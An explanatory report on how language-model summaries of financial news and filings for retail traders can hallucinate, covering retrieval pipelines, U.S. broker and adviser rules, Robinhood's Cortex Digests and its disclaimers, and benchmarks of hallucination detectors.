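# Hallucination risk when language models summarize financial information for retail traders

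## What an AI market summary is and which rules it meets

An AI market summary is a short text about an investment that a language model writes from news, company filings or price data. A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Brokerage apps show these summaries near a share's price chart, news services attach them to articles, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT write them on request. The typical reader is a retail trader, a private person who buys and sells investments for themselves and wants to know in a few sentences what a company reported or why its shares moved.

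The main weakness of these summaries is hallucination. A model can present false or unsupported information as fact, in the same fluent prose as the rest of the text, and a reader with a brokerage app can act on the error within seconds. Almazora reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) that a quarter of the members of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance written for 2026, ranks summarizing and extracting information as the members' most common use, but firms have so far concentrated on internal work, and text for customers is only part of this use.

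### From documents to a trade button

Commercial products differ and their makers publish little about them, but the basic sequence of steps is well understood. For *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built an open research prototype that answers questions about listed companies, and they logged what happened at each step.

Software first collects the material. *Cortex Digests methodology*, the American broker Robinhood's account of the summaries in its app, lists news services, research reports, live market data, analysts' ratings, customers' aggregate trading activity and statistics computed from past prices. If a source is wrong or out of date, anything based on it will have the same fault. If a source is missing, the model may use whatever its training text contained. Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for Amazon's current share price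 without supplying a quote. It answered $3,400, which matched the price before Amazon split its shares, when the current price was $254.21. The same model copied the live quote correctly when given it, so a data feed fixed the error without a better model.

A quarterly report to the American securities regulator can run to 60 or 100 pages, so the software next cuts documents into passages (about 220 words each in FinVeriQA) and selects those that best match the question. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. Cutting can separate numbers from the context needed to interpret them. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) points out that financial reports hold thousands of nearly identical numbers, and that a header some distance above often gives their unit and year. Without that header, the figure 412 could mean thousands or millions, this year or last. Even a splitter designed to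 keep headers with the passages left 28.9% of the passages containing numbers in one 780-page report without a fiscal year. Simple software faults can also lose text. FinVeriQA's first version found the heading "Risk Factors" in the table of contents of an NVIDIA filing and returned 40 characters instead of the chapter.

Matching can also go wrong when the passages are intact. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes passages that share keywords with a question but answer a different one. It also describes relevant passages that are never retrieved, in which case the model may invent something to fill the gap. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on company filings in *Fin-RATE* and repeatedly found material from the wrong company or year when a question covered several companies or years.

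The model then writes the summary under a set of instructions. Those in FinVeriQA are typical: use only these facts, cite them, copy numbers exactly, write three to six sentences, and give no advice. Such instructions make errors less likely but cannot rule them out, because the model still composes the text by predicting what comes next. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts the resulting errors in financial summaries into seven types, including facts attached to the wrong company, wrong numbers, dropped or reversed negations, and causes that appear nowhere in the source. An otherwise correct sentence can contain one error. *CHI* (2026) gives the example of a summary with the right buyer and acquisition but a price of $4.2 billion instead of the source's $2.8 billion.

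Language models can also get arithmetic wrong. Mistral-7B gave a fall from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion as a rise of 6.83%. Newer models make such errors far less often, but FinVeriQA avoids them by leaving every calculation to ordinary code. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar choice for the broker's chat assistant, which can query a small database for exact figures.

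Invented causes are harder to prevent through engineering. Robinhood (2025) advertises its summaries as "decoding what's driving stock price movements", which many readers want. Often the available documents record that a share fell but do not establish why. A model used in a product built to give reasons may then invent one, and checking the tables in the company's accounts will not reveal the error.

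Most systems therefore check the draft before anyone sees it. Some checks are plain code. For example, FinVeriQA's validator confirms that each cited passage exists and that each number in the draft appears in the notes the model worked from. If a draft fails twice, the system prints a fixed template instead. Other checks use a detector, which is software that estimates whether a statement is a hallucination. The detector is often a second language model with strict instructions. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) are to pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to fail doubtful sentences.

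A check can't catch an error in something it doesn't compare, such as which company a figure belongs to. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it answered with revenue figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker. The prototype still drew these figures from a built-in sample file. The validator passed every number because each appeared in the notes, but it did not check which company the notes described. The system then answered a question about Alphabet with AMD's figures as well, because they were left in memory from the previous question. Checking also takes time, and timeliness is a major selling point of these products. Robinhood's assistant screens each block of an answer before showing it, and Dubovitskiy and colleagues say users can feel the delay.

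Finally, Robinhood shows the summaries on each share's page, where customers can also trade the share, with a notice that "accuracy is not guaranteed". The broker refreshes them periodically, with extra updates when news breaks, so a summary that was right in the morning can be wrong by the time someone opens it. The chat assistant further shortens the path from reading to trading by letting customers talk through a trading idea and then place the order, according to Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025).

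### Source-faithful is not the same as true

An invented company reports that quarterly revenue rose 3% to $412 million and leaves its forecast for the year unchanged. Its shares fall 6% that day. A news story includes all these facts but gives no reason for the fall. A model summarizes the story as follows: "Shares dropped 6% after the company reported a 3% fall in revenue and cut its forecast."

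The sentence contains two hallucinations. The model reversed the direction of revenue, perhaps carrying over the direction of the share price, and invented a forecast cut to explain the drop. Revenue of $412 million after a 3% rise means the company took in $400 million in the earlier period; after a 3% fall, the earlier figure would have been about $425 million. A shareholder who trusts the summary could sell in the false belief that the business is shrinking and its outlook has worsened.

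A validator that only matches numbers would pass this sentence, because the 3% and the 6% both appear in the story. A measure of overall similarity might pass it too, since the text shares most of its words with an accurate version. This is why *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) argues for verifying claims one at a time.

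A summary is source-faithful when the documents behind it support every claim it makes. The example fails that test. If the reporter had misread the company's announcement and printed a 3% fall in revenue and a cut forecast, a summary repeating the story would be source-faithful but just as false. A claim can also be true without being source-faithful. This would happen if the model guessed, correctly but without support from the documents, that the shares fell because a large investor was selling. A reader would have no way to tell that the guess was correct.

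Most automatic checks measure faithfulness to the source, because the source is the text available for comparison. Rajpurohit and colleagues showed the limit of this by planting a wrong figure in otherwise accurate passages from company filings. When Mistral-7B generated the answers, comparing them with the altered passages missed most of the errors, while comparing them with the originals caught most of them. The researchers supplied the correct passages for the second comparison, but a live product may not have them. Even so, a firm that wants true summaries needs to check them against something other than the copy the model used. For a revenue figure, the obvious choice is the company's own filing.

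The two standards also correspond to two definitions of hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* defines it as any claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. FINRA defines it as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information", without mentioning a source. A summary that repeats the reporter's mistake is a hallucination only under FINRA's definition. A broker could buy a tool with an excellent faithfulness score and still give its customers false statements.

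### The American rules in outline

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA do most of the regulating. The SEC is the federal agency for the securities markets, and it writes and enforces rules. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that brokers must join. It writes conduct rules, examines its members and disciplines them. *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, by Caspi, Felber and Gillis, explains how the two divide regulatory responsibility.

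A broker carries out customers' trades. An investment adviser is a person or firm paid to advise others about securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs brokers, and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs advisers. The distinction remains even though many brokers now offer services that look much like advice.

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve their interests. SEC staff describe it in a bulletin as combining a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice that suits the client's goals, needs and tolerance for risk. The duty of loyalty requires advisers to disclose conflicts of interest and not put their own interests ahead of the client's. The same fiduciary duty applies to robo-advisers, which are investment advisers that give advice mainly through software.

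Brokers have a narrower duty. Schwab tells its customers that brokers must put a client's interests first only when they make a recommendation. A recommendation is, roughly, a communication that a customer would reasonably take as a suggestion to trade or to follow a strategy, but neither the SEC nor FINRA has defined exactly which communications qualify.

Brokers historically had to meet a suitability standard, which required a recommendation to fit the customer's circumstances. Since 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has set a higher standard for recommendations to retail customers. Under the official text, eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker making a recommendation "shall act in the best interest of the retail customer". The broker must meet obligations of disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance, and what remains of the suitability standard is mainly in the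 care obligation. A broker who urged a pensioner to put all her savings into one volatile share could break the rule even if every figure were correct, because these standards are not chiefly about accuracy.

Disclosure rules cover what a firm must tell customers about itself and its dealings with them. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must give "full and fair disclosure" of certain material facts in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Preparing for Reg BI Exams* (2020). Brokers and advisers must also provide a short relationship summary, *Form CRS*, when the relationship starts or the account changes. These documents help a customer judge the firm, but they would not correct the reported revenue of the $412 million company.

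The rules most directly relevant to hallucination are those against false statements. Caspi and colleagues write that the SEC and FINRA both prohibit false, exaggerated or misleading claims in communications with clients, and that promotional material must treat risks and benefits in a balanced way. These standards apply even when a communication makes no recommendation. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they still bind a broker when a model wrote the text.

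Beyond these rules, the SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to anyone, licensed or not. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a cut forecast clearly qualifies. But a violation requires intent or recklessness, so a single unnoticed software error will rarely amount to fraud. A firm that keeps publishing summaries it knows are wrong would find it much harder to defend itself.

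### Three kinds of deployer

These duties apply to people and firms, not to models, so the rules for a summary depend on its deployer, the firm that puts it in front of readers, whether or not that firm built the model. The law would treat the sentence about falling revenue and a cut forecast differently depending on whether it reached a retail trader through a regulated firm, a publisher or a general chatbot company.

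A regulated firm, such as a broker or an investment adviser, has the heaviest regulatory burden. The rules on communications apply to its summaries from the start, and it must supervise how it produces them. If a summary amounts to a recommendation or personal advice, the best-interest or fiduciary duty also applies.

Publishers are largely exempt from these rules. The Advisers Act excludes a publisher if its advice is impersonal, its commentary is disinterested and not promotional, and its publication has a general and regular circulation. A newspaper that attaches the same AI market summary to an article for every subscriber fits that description fairly well. A service that tailors the summary to each reader's holdings, or issues one only when a price jumps, fits it less well. An excluded publisher is still subject to the general antifraud rule, but it has no fiduciary duty and therefore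 no obligation to consider whether a trade would suit the reader.

It is unclear whether the duties of brokers and advisers apply to a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot, because it neither carries out trades nor presents itself as an adviser. This is so even when the chatbot's answer about the $412 million company is word for word the one a broker would have to supervise. The chatbot was not designed for financial advice, but a user can tell it her income and savings, ask what to do with them, and get a personal reply. The company operating the chatbot is easy to identify, so Caspi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no clearly identifiable person or company can be held liable for what such a tool advises.

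## Robinhood's Cortex Digests

Robinhood is a broker, so the rules on communications with customers apply to Cortex Digests, its AI market summaries. Each digest gives a few sentences on why a price may be moving.

Robinhood (2025) announced the product in March 2025. Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Announces Strategies, Banking, And Cortex Products* reprints the company's pitch that it would help customers answer "Why is this stock going up or down today?" Digests reached American customers that summer and British customers in August, when Robinhood (2025) reported hundreds of thousands of users. By the first quarter of 2026 the total was nearly 1 million, according to company results reprinted in FX News Group's *Robinhood shares drop 7% after revenues fall 17% to $1.07B*. That is under 4% of the broker's roughly 27 million retail investors, a figure given in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood brings AI-powered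 Cortex to RIAs on TradePMR* (2026), and it includes people who opened a digest only once. InvestmentNews also reports more than one million Cortex users, but that figure is for the AI assistant. In its July results, Robinhood (2026) highlighted 4.8 million subscribers to Gold, the $5-a-month membership that American customers need to see digests, but gave no newer figure for digest users.

In December 2025, Robinhood announced digests of a customer's whole portfolio (Robinhood, 2025). In September 2026, it announced software agents that can analyze the market and trade for the customer (Robinhood, 2026). By default, the customer must approve each trade, but can turn this requirement off.

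Axios reported that the AI brokerage launched by Public, a rival broker, in November 2025 lets customers build their own exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments that trade like a share. Public's customers start with an idea of what to own, whereas a Robinhood digest offers a reason for a price move that has already happened.

### What goes into a digest

According to Robinhood, the news comes from services such as Benzinga, TipRanks and MT Newswires, and cryptocurrency news comes from CoinDesk, Decrypt and The Block. Robinhood's *Cortex Digests Disclosure* (2025) also lists Sherwood Media, a news outlet in the same corporate group, as a possible source. The American digests also use customers' combined trading data, which Robinhood does not list as a source in Singapore.

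Robinhood also lists ten technical indicators (price statistics), including average prices over 20, 50 and 200 days and the relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains and losses. Ordinary code can calculate these exactly, but they are poor explanations for a price move. "The shares slid below their 50-day average" mostly restates the fall, though a reader may take it as the reason. Some traders do sell when a price falls below such an average, but the indicator cannot show that they did so that day.

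Robinhood chooses which stocks get digests mainly by how often customers view their pages. This probably helps accuracy, since popular companies get more press coverage and the model has more to work from. But any cryptocurrency that customers can trade may have a digest, including coins that get little news coverage and publish no quarterly accounts to check a claim against. Digests may also disappear while a company goes through a share split, merger or spin-off, according to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests*. Robinhood gives no reason, but old and new share prices are easy to confuse during these events, as Mistral-7B did with Amazon's.

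Robinhood can update a digest as soon as five minutes after the last version if there is enough relevant news, but it doesn't promise updates at regular intervals. When breaking news triggers an extra update, a lightning bolt appears beside the time stamp, and anyone reading the old version gets a notification. Robinhood describes no such alert for customers who have already read the old version and closed it. Updating quickly is also risky because the first reports of an event are often incomplete.

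Before publishing a digest, Robinhood applies what it calls guardrails to "verify factual consistency, style, and compliance", but it does not explain how they work. Engineers usually use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source text. That meaning fits Robinhood's disclosure, in which the company says it has not verified third parties' statements.

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automated write-up of a talk by Robinhood, adds that the company evaluates its AI tools, including digests, using a second language model as a judge and human feedback. This is evidence that Robinhood tests the tools during development, but not that a person reads each digest before customers do. According to AWS's *Robinhood case study*, the company checks every response from a separate tool, used in financial-crime investigations, for hallucinations and pauses the work until the response passes. Robinhood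 may do the same for digests, but it has not said so.

### Why price moves are hard to explain

A digest can get every figure right and still give a false reason for a price move. Trading records show the price, quantity and time of each trade, but not why anyone traded, and different people may have sold for different reasons. Journalists and analysts therefore infer the cause, largely from timing. To confirm that news caused a fall, they would need to know what the price would have done without it.

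For example, Robinhood's own shares fell 7% after the company published its first-quarter results in April 2026. FX News Group's headline paired the drop with a 17% fall in revenue. Barchart's *The top 5 analyst questions from Robinhood's Q1 earnings call* attributed it to revenue growth that missed Wall Street's expectations, even though revenue had risen 15.1%. Both revenue figures are correct, because the 17% fall is from the previous quarter and the 15.1% rise is from the same quarter a year earlier. But they suggest different explanations for the drop, either that the business was shrinking or that it was growing less than investors expected. Barchart's explanation is more plausible because share prices already reflect what investors expect, but nobody can check it against the sellers' actual reasons.

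The headline also places the share price fall after the revenue fall without stating that one caused the other, though it seems to imply it. A model that shortened this to "shares fell 7% because revenue dropped 17%" would add a causal claim.

The third-quarter results in October raised the same difficulty. EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) reported that revenue from cryptocurrency trading fell 55% from a year earlier. TMTPost's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026) put that revenue at $120 million. It had been $100 million in the second quarter, so it had also risen 20% in three months. A digest could accurately report either the fall or the rise, and a reader would draw opposite conclusions from each.

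Robinhood's shares fell about 4.8% in after-hours trading. SmartArena's *Robinhood* (2026), a Slovak market page, says under the heading "Why the market is moving" that the cause was "probably" weaker earnings per share and the drop in crypto revenue. A summary that omitted "probably" would present a guess as fact, and even one that kept the word could be faithful to the source but wrong about the cause.

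Beta, another indicator on Robinhood's list, can help partly explain a price move because it measures how strongly a share tends to move with the market. If a share has a beta of 1.5 and the S&P 500 index falls 2%, the expected fall is 1.5 × 2%, or 3%. If the share actually falls 5%, about two percentage points are left for other causes. Robinhood does not say whether its software makes this calculation, which cannot show which of several news stories accounts for the remainder. Sometimes none of them does; for example, a fund may have sold a large holding because its investors wanted their money back.

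For many price moves, the most accurate summary would be that no clear cause is known. Robinhood says its digests cover what "may be" driving a price, but it does not say whether the software can decline to offer a reason.

### What Robinhood disclaims

The 2025 disclosure states that a digest is not research, a recommendation to buy, sell or hold, or an endorsement of any product, and that it lacks "the requisite information needed to make an investment decision". Yet in the British launch announcement, Robinhood presented digests as a way to "form a thesis or validate signals before entering a trade", so a customer who follows the marketing will use the text for the purpose the disclosure warns against.

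Robinhood also does not guarantee the accuracy, timeliness or completeness of third-party information in a digest. This disclaimer covers a news service's mistakes but does not mention that the model may misreport an accurate story. The help pages say more generally that accuracy is not guaranteed, but they attach this to a statement that the sources are "deemed reliable", and they don't mention hallucination either. The Singapore version, Robinhood's *Cortex Digests Disclosure* (2026), uses essentially the same wording a year later.

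Robinhood accepts no obligation to update a digest if its information "later becomes inaccurate or incomplete", and each digest is current only as of its time stamp. That is reasonable for a share price, but the clause concerns text that was accurate when published and later went out of date. The disclosure contains no commitment either way on digests that were wrong from the start, and no procedure for telling people who have already read them.

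Robinhood is more open about the risks of its chat assistant than about those of its digests. In a February notice, Robinhood (2026) warns that the assistant's answers may contain "errors, inaccuracies, omissions, or outdated information" and tells customers to verify them before acting. The accompanying agreement (Robinhood, 2026) excludes liability for investment losses as far as the law allows. Such warnings may or may not protect customers, but a customer who reads only the digest notice learns less about how the technology fails.

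### From one share to a whole portfolio

Robinhood now offers digests at three levels. The adviser's version, the Strategies Digest, began rolling out in December 2025, before the portfolio digest, according to Robinhood's *YES/NO event product announcements*.

| | Stock digest | Portfolio digest | Strategies Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One share, ETF or cryptocurrency | All the customer's holdings | A portfolio that the adviser manages |
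| Period | The current move | Mainly the day's change, plus coming events | The last seven days |
| Who chooses the investments | The customer | The customer | Robinhood's affiliated adviser |
| Warning about errors | Accuracy not guaranteed | Accuracy not guaranteed | Names hallucinations |

A portfolio digest has sections on the state of the market, the holdings that did most to change the portfolio's value, and the holdings whose prices moved most. Code can reliably calculate how much each holding contributed. For example, a share that makes up 20% of a portfolio and falls 5% lowers the portfolio's value by 1%. The reason the share fell remains uncertain, and a portfolio digest may have to explain several moves at once. If 2% of explanations were wrong and the errors were independent, almost 10% of digests with five explanations would contain at least one false one.

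Personal data also weakens one of Robinhood's arguments that digests are not advice, though whether they legally count as advice is a separate question. When the stock digest reached Britain, Lane wrote for the company in *Cortex Digests is here* that the tool had no information about a customer's goals, risk tolerance or time horizon, and so was not a robo-adviser. A portfolio digest may still lack that information, but it uses the customer's holdings, and Robinhood advertises it as "actionable context". Oren Naim, a Robinhood vice president, told Axios that the team was not building an adviser and wanted to give an objective summary of both sides.

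The Strategies Digest comes with a managed account at Robinhood Asset Management, an SEC-registered investment adviser that owes its clients a fiduciary duty. In this digest's notice, the bluntest of the three, Robinhood calls generative AI "an imperfect technology" and warns that these digests "may contain inaccuracies, errors, or hallucinations". It also describes the guardrails more modestly, as a way to "monitor for" factual consistency rather than verify it.

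The notice also states that the digests do not reflect the adviser's views or opinions, although the adviser chose the investments they describe. By contrast, Robinhood says that any forward-looking statements in the adviser's separate Insights feature rest on its "current views and assumptions". A client who taps through from a Strategies Digest can also read why the adviser holds an investment, in text that its staff wrote without AI.

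Nothing Robinhood has published suggests that the Strategies Digest is less reliable than the other two. It draws on the same news services, and Robinhood describes its safeguards in nearly the same words. The difference in the warnings probably reflects who drafted them more than how often each product is wrong. Readers of stock digests face the same kind of risk but get a weaker warning.

### What Robinhood has not published

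Robinhood does not give an error rate for any of the three digests in its help pages, notices or announcements, which is the most important omission. It also does not disclose there how many drafts the guardrails reject, whether people review a sample afterwards or how often it has withdrawn a digest. Robinhood says it tested the chat assistant to meet "certain quality standards" before launch, but does not name them. Its engineers have been more open about the assistant's faults, and list missing data and data that does not match the rest of the app among customers' biggest frustrations with Cortex (Robinhood, 2026).

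Staff could fairly easily measure the error rate for figures by comparing each number in a random sample of digests with the company's filing or the market data. The reasons a digest gives are harder to check because there is no record of the true cause. Robinhood could still measure how often a stated reason appears in the digest's sources. This would catch reasons the model invented, but not wrong reasons repeated from the sources.

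In its August 2025 announcement, Robinhood reported that 95% of the American customers it surveyed "love using the product", and that customers found the information up to date and the sources relevant. It did not say how many people it surveyed, how it chose them or what it asked. If it surveyed mainly regular users, it would have missed those who had lost trust in digests. Even a larger and better satisfaction survey would not measure accuracy, because a customer who believes a false explanation has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

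## Tests of language models on company filings and financial news

Robinhood publishes no error rate for its digests, so the best public evidence on how often such text is wrong comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or documents with known answers. Some measure how often a language model misstates a financial document, and others measure how often a detector flags the mistake.

### How often models misstate filings

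Islam and colleagues published FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' SEC filings, in 2023. Thrift (2026) reports in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a review on an accounting-software company's blog, that GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of the time, failed on 81% of a 150-question sample even with software to search the filings. Some of these failures were refusals to answer, so the model invented answers to fewer than 81% of the questions. Gupta, Sharma and Zhao tested the GPT-4 family on financial news in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts* and found it brittle on longer inputs, even on simple tasks.

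These results are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* reported much higher scores for newer models. The test has 204 questions about metrics that a long document does not contain, and a model passes if it does not invent evidence for them. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. But GLM-5.1 scored 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal. The test covers only one kind of failure, so a model with a perfect score could still misreport a figure that is in the document or invent a reason for a price move.

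Small models do worse, but a firm that produces many summaries has a financial reason to use them. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark in which a model must find figures in a company filing and calculate with them. Qwen3-8B answered 69.9% correctly, Gemma-2-9B 68.1% and Llama-3.1-8B 60.1%. Wang switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode to make the comparison fair, so Qwen3 would probably do better with it on.

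### When financial training makes things worse

A firm might try to improve a small model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of financial writing. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (September 2026), Li and Liu tried this with a version of Mistral-7B. They trained one version on about 1,000 examples of financial prose and another on a further 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. They then had the original and both new versions summarize 240 passages.

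Half the passages contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries must have been invented. The original model invented one in 0.8% of these summaries. The version trained on prose did so in 96.7%, and the version with extra training in calculation did so in 90.0%. Across all 240 passages, the rates were 5.4%, 82.5% and 90.8%, although the paper's abstract gives the last figure as 98%. The overall rates are less reliable because the automatic check sometimes flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly from a real filing.

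The fine-tuned models had memorized boilerplate phrases and inserted them regardless of the company. Half the summaries from the version with extra training contained "USD 1011 million". In another experiment, training only on calculations raised the share of answers within 1% of the correct value from zero to 32%. Li and Liu conclude that a model can get better at arithmetic without learning when to leave a number out.

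The experiment with Mistral-7B gives firms good reason to test a model again after fine-tuning, especially since the new version may sound more professional than the one it replaces. It doesn't show that all financial fine-tuning is harmful, because Mistral-7B is small and old, and none of the training examples taught it to leave out figures that the source lacked.

### Ten kinds of error

A single error rate combines mistakes that would mislead a trader in different ways. *From Tokens to Semantics*, the September 2026 study by researchers at the bank BNY, lists ten kinds of error in all. The examples below illustrate them using the invented company that reported a 3% rise in quarterly revenue to $412 million and left its forecast unchanged.

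| Kind of error | What the model does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Attributes a fact to the wrong company or person | A rival's revenue appears as the company's own |
| Wrong number | Misstates a figure, percentage or date | Revenue was $421 million |
| Flipped negation | Drops or reverses a "not" | The company did change its forecast |
| Confused time | Puts an event in the wrong order or period | Revenue rose 3% over the full year |
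| Invented cause | Links events that the source does not link | Shares fell because growth was slow |
| Unsupported inference | Draws a conclusion that goes beyond the source | The results point to weakening demand |
| Invented detail | Adds a specific that the source lacks | The chief executive blamed exchange rates |
| Merged claims | Fuses separate statements into a false one | Revenue and the forecast both rose 3% |
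| Dropped qualifier | Makes a tentative claim definite | A preliminary revenue figure appears as final |
| Over-generalization | Widens a narrow claim | Revenue is up 3% across the industry |

The false summary of this company read, "Shares dropped 6% after the company reported a 3% fall in revenue and cut its forecast." The revenue error is best classed as a wrong number, because the model changed +3% to −3%. The source contains no "not", though a judge might also call the error a flipped negation.

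The forecast cut is harder to classify. Changing "unchanged" to "changed" flips a negation, and making the change a cut adds an invented detail. The word "after" also suggests that the results caused the drop in the share price. That link is not in the news story, so it is an invented cause. Reviewers could reasonably count two, three or four errors in the sentence, so a firm that wants to compare error rates over time has to set its counting rules first.

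To build a test from the list, the BNY researchers had a language model write 200 fictional financial texts of about 500 words each, most with traps for one kind of error. A text meant to provoke swapped entities, for instance, mentions at least three similar-sounding banks or executives close together. The traps make the test useful for comparing detectors, but the error rate on these texts is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary news. The study does not report detection results separately for each kind of error.

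### Detectors that can read the filing

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) uses SEC filings to test hallucination detectors. A detector receives a question, a document and an answer, and must decide whether the answer is a hallucination. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a similar benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, describes PHANTOM as a test of source faithfulness, so PHANTOM does not cover mistakes in the filings themselves.

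Chen, Zhu and Wang describe in *Beyond Binary Detection* (November 2026) how Ji and colleagues built PHANTOM. They took passages of about 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, from annual reports, current reports, fund summaries and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before votes. They used Llama-3.3-70B to write faithful and hallucinated answers, and human experts validated some of them. They then surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end.

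The detectors' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a detector's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations it catches). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1. On the short passages, Thrift reports 0.882 for Qwen3-30B with reasoning and 0.848 for a version without it. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.916, but it had written the answers it was judging. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B did little better than guessing. All the models did worse on longer documents. Fine-tuning small models to detect hallucinations considerably improved their detection, whereas Li and Liu's fine-tuning for financial writing made results worse.

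These scores may overstate how well the detectors work, because PHANTOM's hallucinated answers are much longer than its faithful ones. Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers have more than 55 words, compared with about a quarter of the faithful ones. A rule that flagged every answer over 55 words would therefore have precision and recall of roughly 75% each, and an F1 of about 0.75, without using the filing. A detector that scores 0.85 may have learned to rely partly on length.

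Scores are lower on a benchmark that is not specific to finance. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, and none reached an F1 of 0.7. On the paper's new set of questions, the detectors' scores fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters (two or three pages).

### Which errors detectors miss

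Chen and colleagues tested how often a detector based on a language model misses different types of hallucination. They had a model write hallucinated answers in nine categories to 454 questions from PHANTOM, and used a separate check to confirm that the answers were hallucinations. The detector missed about 22% of them overall, but the rate varied widely by category.

| Category | Confirmed hallucinations | Share missed |
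|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM's usual style of hallucination | 301 | 46.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 400 | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instructions | 396 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inferences | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucinations | 453 | 23.6% |
| Wrong companies, people or other entities | 357 | 17.6% |
| Wrong times | 441 | 11.1% |
| Wrong numbers | 400 | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulatory claims | 452 | 5.3% |

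The detector was good at catching a changed number in an otherwise correct answer. It was much worse at catching faulty reasoning and conclusions that the filing did not support, which are similar to invented reasons for a price move. In several categories, answers that departed further from the correct one were harder to catch, perhaps because they contained no single wrong word or figure to find. Document length made no measurable difference, unlike in the other studies.

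Small differences between the categories deserve little weight, because the paper's figures sometimes conflict. For example, it gives this detector's accuracy on wrong times as 100% in one place and its miss rate on them as 11.1% in another.

For the paper's headline result, Chen and colleagues rewrote the detector's instructions and raised its accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. But 3,654 of the 4,085 usable test answers were hallucinations, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89.4%, well above the original detector. The improved detector was also given the correct answer to compare with the one it was judging. A live product would not have the correct answer, and if it did, it could show that answer to the reader.

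### Looking for signs of doubt

Some detectors look for signs that the model was unsure, without using the source. One method, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same request several times and groups the answers by meaning. The score is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. Ten answers that split seven to three between two meanings score 0.61, and ten with the same meaning score zero.

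Detecting hallucinations by grouping similar versions of a summary works badly when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the BNY test of financial summaries, all ten versions fell into one group in 99% of the hallucinated cases, so the basic method scored zero. The grouping probably contributed to the problem because it compares whole summaries, and two summaries that differ in one figure look almost the same.

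The researchers measured each detection method with AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random sound answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best of 13 methods reached 0.75 on summaries by GPT-5.4, but the best result for GPT-5.1 was only 0.52. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), notes the same weakness in detectors that rely on uncertainty, which often fail when a model is confident and wrong.

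Wang looked inside the model for signs of such errors. As a language model writes, each layer produces long lists of numbers. Wang took the lists from a layer two thirds of the way through the model, averaged them over the whole answer, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the averages whether the answer was correct. The probe calculates σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of averages, w and b are weights learned from graded answers, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

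To find confident mistakes, Wang took every FinQA question that a model had got wrong, plus a random sample of those it had got right, and had the model answer each one eight more times. Wrong answers that the model repeated every time made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. Among each model's consistent answers, the probe separated wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. The best single signal from the model's output, such as the probability it gave to its own words, reached only 0.55 to 0.62. However, a probe on a model with random weights scored about 0.63 in a smaller trial, so surface features of the text explain part of the result.

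The probe did particularly well on sign errors, such as a rise reported as a fall. The false 3% fall in revenue is one example. The probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 on these errors, while a combination of the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61.

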